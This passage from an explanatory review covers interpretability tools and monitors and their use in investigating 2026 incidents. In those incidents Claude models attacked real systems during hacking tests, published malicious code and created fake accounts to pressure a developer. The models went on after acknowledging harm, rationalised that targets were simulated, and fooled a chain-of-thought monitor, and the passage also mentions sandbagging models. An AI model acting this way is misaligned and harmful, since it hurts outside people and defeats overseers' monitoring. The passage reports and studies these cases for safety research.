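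The researchers tried SAEs only after the game, when they already knew the answers. Some features looked suspicious, but it was unclear whether the auditors could have used them without making more false accusations. The game had only one team of auditors and too few models to estimate a detection rate for any method. The sandbagging models may also have been unusually hard to catch, because the researchers had trained them to underperform directly, without needing to reason about it in writing.

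### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested internal tools on behaviours that models had developed on their own. Nobody knows the true causes of these behaviours, so the team asked whether the tools help predict what would change them.

In one example, Gemma-3-27B read a script with a function called randomNum(max, min) and described randomNum(10, 2) as returning values from 2 to 9, when it returns values from 2 to 11. The model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When an AI investigator renamed the parameters to *a* and *b*, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30, so the original names had caused most of the mistakes.

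The team collected many such experiments automatically. It then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to affect the behaviour. In some runs, Opus could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. Its predictions were no better with any of the three tools than when it only read the conversation. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. It also held after another AI system spent a night trying to find better ways to use the tools.

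Opus did take the tools' output into account. On the randomNum question, the NLA described the model as probably generating an integer "between min and max", which pointed to the right cause. In other cases, the output lacked the relevant information or was misleading. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools usually described the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, both of which Opus could already see, but almost never described how one led to the other. For changes that affected the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly stated a causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

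These behaviours were mostly simple mistakes and odd choices. Tools that read activations may be more useful for detecting elaborate deception, which is harder to spot from the conversation. The team still recommends treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

An attribution graph is meant to supply the missing link between prompt and behaviour, but this test didn't include graphs either. They might do better, at least where the behaviour depends on a single token and not on where the model directs its attention. The same experiments could settle whether they do if Opus received a labelled graph instead of the NLA's descriptions.

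## What do investigators use when a frontier model misbehaves?

In 2026, several Claude models attacked real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Investigators had to work out the cause from whatever evidence they could get. They couldn't check their conclusions against a known answer, as they could in an auditing game, because researchers hadn't planted the behaviour.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve secret data. Testers switch off the usual safeguards against hacking to see what the model can do. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, all in exercises built by the same outside company. Each prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

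In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, from which 15 outside systems installed it, and later got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. An internal research model broke into unrelated systems after its own target shut down, but stopped attacking one when it recognised a real company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but a second configuration error prevented it from quitting, and it eventually broke into a third party's machine.

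The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also had an incident in July, during a test in which it deliberately allowed internet access. It found that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real developer's project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer into accepting it. UK AISI reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that nobody was harmed.

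### Searching the transcripts

Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, and it found three of the company's four incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting material for an independent investigation by METR, and they found the fourth incident in those transcripts before METR had produced any findings.

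Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar severity.

This is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to measure how reliable the search is. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also designed the wider search after it knew what the four looked like.

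### What reruns showed about Mythos 5

In July, Anthropic said that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed these were part of a simulation. It based this on the models' chains of thought, which kept describing the internet as simulated. In September it withdrew the explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs from the model's own statements. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

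Much of the evidence for this change came from reruns. The researchers cut off a transcript partway through, edited what the model had just seen, and let the model continue from there many times. Another Claude model simulated the responses to the original model's actions where needed, and a third graded what the original model did.

Investigators first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. They showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly interpreted the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It called the evidence part of the simulation in 72%, and didn't address whether it was real in the rest. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but rarely did so during the task.

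The researchers then reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the system was real. The share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the model had been attacking because it believed the system was simulated, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

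Mythos 5 did respond to stronger evidence. When the output included an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet, it never continued by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Its belief about the simulation therefore affected its behavior, but the mere possibility of harming real people didn't stop it.

Reminders of the rules also worked, but not for long. When the last thing in its context was a reminder of which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of reruns. When the reminder was followed by one turn of the model's own activity, it stopped in 55%, and after three turns in 40%. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects it also biased how the model interpreted new evidence.

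Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When asked, it usually said that its target was a real company but that it had permission to attack. Adding more signs that the company was real made little difference, and the model engaged the target in 69% of reruns before the change and 67% after. A notice that access was forbidden lowered this to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read data. The reruns showed that Opus 4.7 responded to information about permission, while the other model changed its behavior little unless it was certain that its target was real. From the transcripts alone, both models seem to have disregarded the same boundary.

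Reruns also showed that a single transcript is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. In one run, the internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company, which looks like restraint. It backed off in only 5.5% of reruns when the researchers replayed that moment and let it take up to ten more actions.

All this is causal evidence about the prompt, but not about the steps inside the model. Each rerun also starts from a history in which the model has already misbehaved, so some of the misbehaviour may just be a continuation of that history, and more reruns won't fix this.

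### What the internal readings added

Anthropic also looked for differences between what Mythos 5 wrote and what its activations represented. The main internal tools were natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words, and the template lens, or T-lens. The T-lens compares an activation with the average activation just before a given word in a large body of text. If the two are similar, the model may be representing something related to that word, even if it doesn't write that word. Attribution graphs are not among the methods listed in the September assessment.

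The researchers used the T-lens to look for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" in passages where Mythos 5 flatly described its environment as simulated. The words registered at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched passages. They also used the NLA to examine 234 actions in which the model called the environment simulated, and found descriptions of it as real in 44 (19%). They excluded cases where the surrounding text raised the question of whether the environment was real, because the NLA could have drawn on that text.

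The T-lens difference is small. The NLA result is more striking, but interpreting it requires knowing how often the same NLA outputs "real" when a model actually is in a simulation. If that rate were also 19% of actions, the result would be uninformative.

Anthropic's other NLA result is weaker still. When Mythos 5 answered questions about whether it might be causing harm and said it wasn't, 4% of its answers produced consistent NLA descriptions of rationalising. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only describe the text.

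The researchers added a comparison for the internal research model, asking whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. In 210 of 300 responses, it answered no and then continued with the task anyway, and 10 of these showed a stable sign of rationalising. The researchers found no reliable sign of rationalising in responses where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This is the right kind of check, but its value depends on how many responses there were in which the model stopped. If the rate were the same 10 in 210, a set of 15 would contain no cases about half the time.

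Anthropic calls the internal evidence weakly suggestive and says it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. But in July, chains of thought led Anthropic to the wrong explanation, which is hard to reconcile with that ranking. The reruns seem to be the strongest evidence in the assessment, because they compare the same model under different conditions. Even without the internal readings, the other evidence would still support the conclusion that Mythos 5 reasoned in a biased way.

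### The institute's investigation

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the institute's own inquiry, which Anthropic's October assessment accompanied. The two organisations shared findings, and a few researchers at each could read the unredacted transcripts. The institute's experiments use the models' actions, answers to questions and full chains of thought, so they did not use attribution graphs either.

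When a transcript gets too long during a task, the agent writes a summary of its work and continues from that. For the main experiment, the institute took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some runs, Mythos 5 then continued the task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. In others, it answered questions about the developer and the scope of the test.

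After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually wrote that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the summary also had a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, had no attacking runs to analyse. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

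The institute also examined the models' reasons for thinking that the developer was simulated. Mythos 5 noticed, for example, that the project contained a file with instructions for an AI coding assistant, and often concluded that the developer was an AI. But plenty of human developers use such assistants. In terms of probability, a piece of evidence E changes the odds as follows:

odds of "simulated" after E = odds before × P(E | simulated) / P(E | real)

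If E is about equally likely either way, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds should hardly change. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid. Mythos 5 used these more often than any other model tested. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion.

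### Where the two organisations agree and differ

Both organisations concluded that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in a way that favoured continuing, and that it could acknowledge a risk of harm and still go ahead. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found it the most aggressive of the models they tested. Both are also concerned about monitoring. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads chains of thought after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated.

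Investigators sometimes draw different lessons from similar numbers. Anthropic writes that when a reminder about scope was the last thing in its context, Mythos 5 obeyed it in 90% of reruns. The institute is concerned that Mythos 5 ignored the warning in its summary in 3 of 25 runs, though it heeded the warning in the other 88%. The set-ups differ, so the similarity doesn't show much, but the two results don't conflict.

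A more substantial disagreement is about why newer models did better in tests. In a simulation of its own incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic didn't find a single root cause, but it suspects that updated training environments caused the improvement. It also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Järviniemi and colleagues think that some of the improvement up to Opus 5.5 may have come from the model noticing that it could be in an alignment test. XenoSpectrum reports that the organisations still disagreed about this in October.

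Better training and better recognition of tests can each lower the attack rate, so both explanations could be right. One way to separate them would be to repeat the Sonnet 4.5 steering experiment on Opus 5.5, suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and checking whether attacks become more common. This requires access to the model's activations. The institute's own hypothesis is that alignment training carries over less well to long tasks than to direct questions, and it says that checking this would require detailed information about training. An outside body can compare models from several companies, as the institute did, but it needs the developer's help to find out where a behaviour came from.

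METR's investigation may provide a further check. Its agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents and initially lasts eight weeks, but can be extended. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The institute is also giving METR its transcripts for an independent review. Anthropic published its September conclusions alongside the announcement of this agreement, so they don't reflect any findings by METR. Transcripts and interviews would let METR check most of those conclusions, but it would also need the model's activations to repeat the NLA readings.

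### Reading activations without tracing a circuit

The main reason to use NLAs and lenses in an investigation like this is that they are faster than circuit tracing. Tracing one token from each of the 1,881 actions in the Mythos 5 transcript would take 31 to 63 hours at the speed of circuit tracing on a 14-billion-parameter model, not counting the time to train a transcoder and label the graphs.

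Lenses are much faster because researchers compute the matrices of the Jacobian lens once and can then apply them to any activation. They can also improve the matrices without making the lens slower to use. The J++ lens, which Anthropic described in October 2026, sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor results. It still uses one matrix per layer, and it revealed the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably.

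An NLA is slower because it has to write a description of each activation vector, but the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance which words to look for. A description can also express a relation, such as "the network is real", that a list of single words can't. NLA descriptions sometimes include made-up details, which training penalizes only if they make the reconstructed activation vector less accurate.

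White-box monitors apply this kind of reading while a model is running, to catch misbehaviour that its text doesn't reveal. The simplest kind is a probe, which computes a score from the activation vector *x*:

s = w · x + b

Training determines *w* and *b*, and the monitor raises an alarm if *s* exceeds a threshold. For a vector with 10,000 dimensions, computing *s* takes about 10,000 multiplications per token, a tiny fraction of the model's own computation, so the monitor can check every token.

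A monitor that reads the model's activations doesn't have to follow its argument, which helps when the argument is misleading. It could still fail if the model's internal state is as biased as its text. In the NLA analysis, about 81% of the actions that described the environment as simulated had no sign of "real" in the activations, so a monitor looking for that sign would have missed them. The 44 actions that did have it might still have been enough to trigger a human review of the run, as long as false alarms were rare.

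None of these tools reveals what produced a representation or what it led to. If an NLA describes the network as real just before Mythos 5 takes a harmful action, we don't know which part of the transcript produced that representation, or whether it influenced the action. Steering can test for that influence by suppressing the representation and checking whether the action changes, but it doesn't identify the steps in between. An attribution graph is meant to show those steps, but it inherits its transcoder's errors and omissions.

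### Two teams change direction

The research teams that built many of these tools have also moved away from tracing mechanisms in full, starting with Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to "pragmatic interpretability" over the past year. They now choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well and that suit their particular skills, and they measure their progress with experiments.

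Nanda's first example in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The example suits the argument well because suppressing a few directions in the model's activations helped answer a practical question about its test scores, even though nobody knew how the model had recognised the tests.

Some researchers insist on experimental feedback because a team reverse-engineering a model can spend months on a more detailed graph with no good way to tell whether it is more accurate. A graph can score well on the usual measures and still contain the wrong steps. A team can detect failure much sooner with a task that has a measurable result, such as predicting how changing a prompt will affect a model's behavior.

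Anthropic's team followed a year later, which is more surprising because it had developed circuit tracing. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its two main applied aims are to detect misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

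Lindsey's reasons come largely from recent events. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes their text less useful for monitoring. The security incidents also created demand for investigations, which often depend on knowing what a model was thinking or what in its context drove its decisions. Lindsey cites Anthropic's assessments of its own and the institute's incidents as examples of the team's recent work. The team is also continuing some basic research on model cognition and how models generalise from their training.

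The incidents support this change in one respect. The investigators needed answers within weeks about very long transcripts from some of the most capable models, and they got most of those answers from reruns. Circuit tracing has had its clearest successes on short prompts in much smaller models. Even there, it often doesn't explain why the model attended to one token and not another, which is likely to matter a great deal in a task lasting many hours.

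But the reruns also left questions that we seem to need a mechanism to answer, such as what causes the momentum effect. Three turns after the reminder about scope, Mythos 5 ignored it more often than not. Perhaps its attention heads had largely stopped attending to the reminder, in which case a developer could simply repeat it every turn. Or perhaps they still attended to it, but something else in the context outweighed it. Repetition might then wear off, and the developer would have to change the training. Reruns can test whether repetition works, but they can't explain why, so nobody would know whether the same fix should work on a different task. An NLA could show that the model still represents the rule, but not what overrides it.

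Researchers have used tracing to answer a question of this kind before. By analyzing attention, they found the feature that steered Haiku away from correct answers after users stated harmful intentions. However, Haiku was answering two-option questions, and the researchers knew in advance which token to explain.

Full tracing could also make the faster tools more trustworthy. Anthropic can't tell whether its NLA detected rationalising or merely described the text. Researchers could check which of the two an NLA tends to do on short examples whose computation they have traced, then interpret its output on long transcripts with more confidence. Testing a tool on planted behaviours takes less work, but it only shows whether the tool finds the right answer, not whether it describes the step that led there.

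These arguments justify keeping some people working on mechanisms, but hardly justify making full reverse-engineering the main goal again. They also suggest starting with a small open model, if one similarly stops obeying a few turns after a reminder. Researchers could trace the failure there with neuron-based methods, without first training a transcoder.
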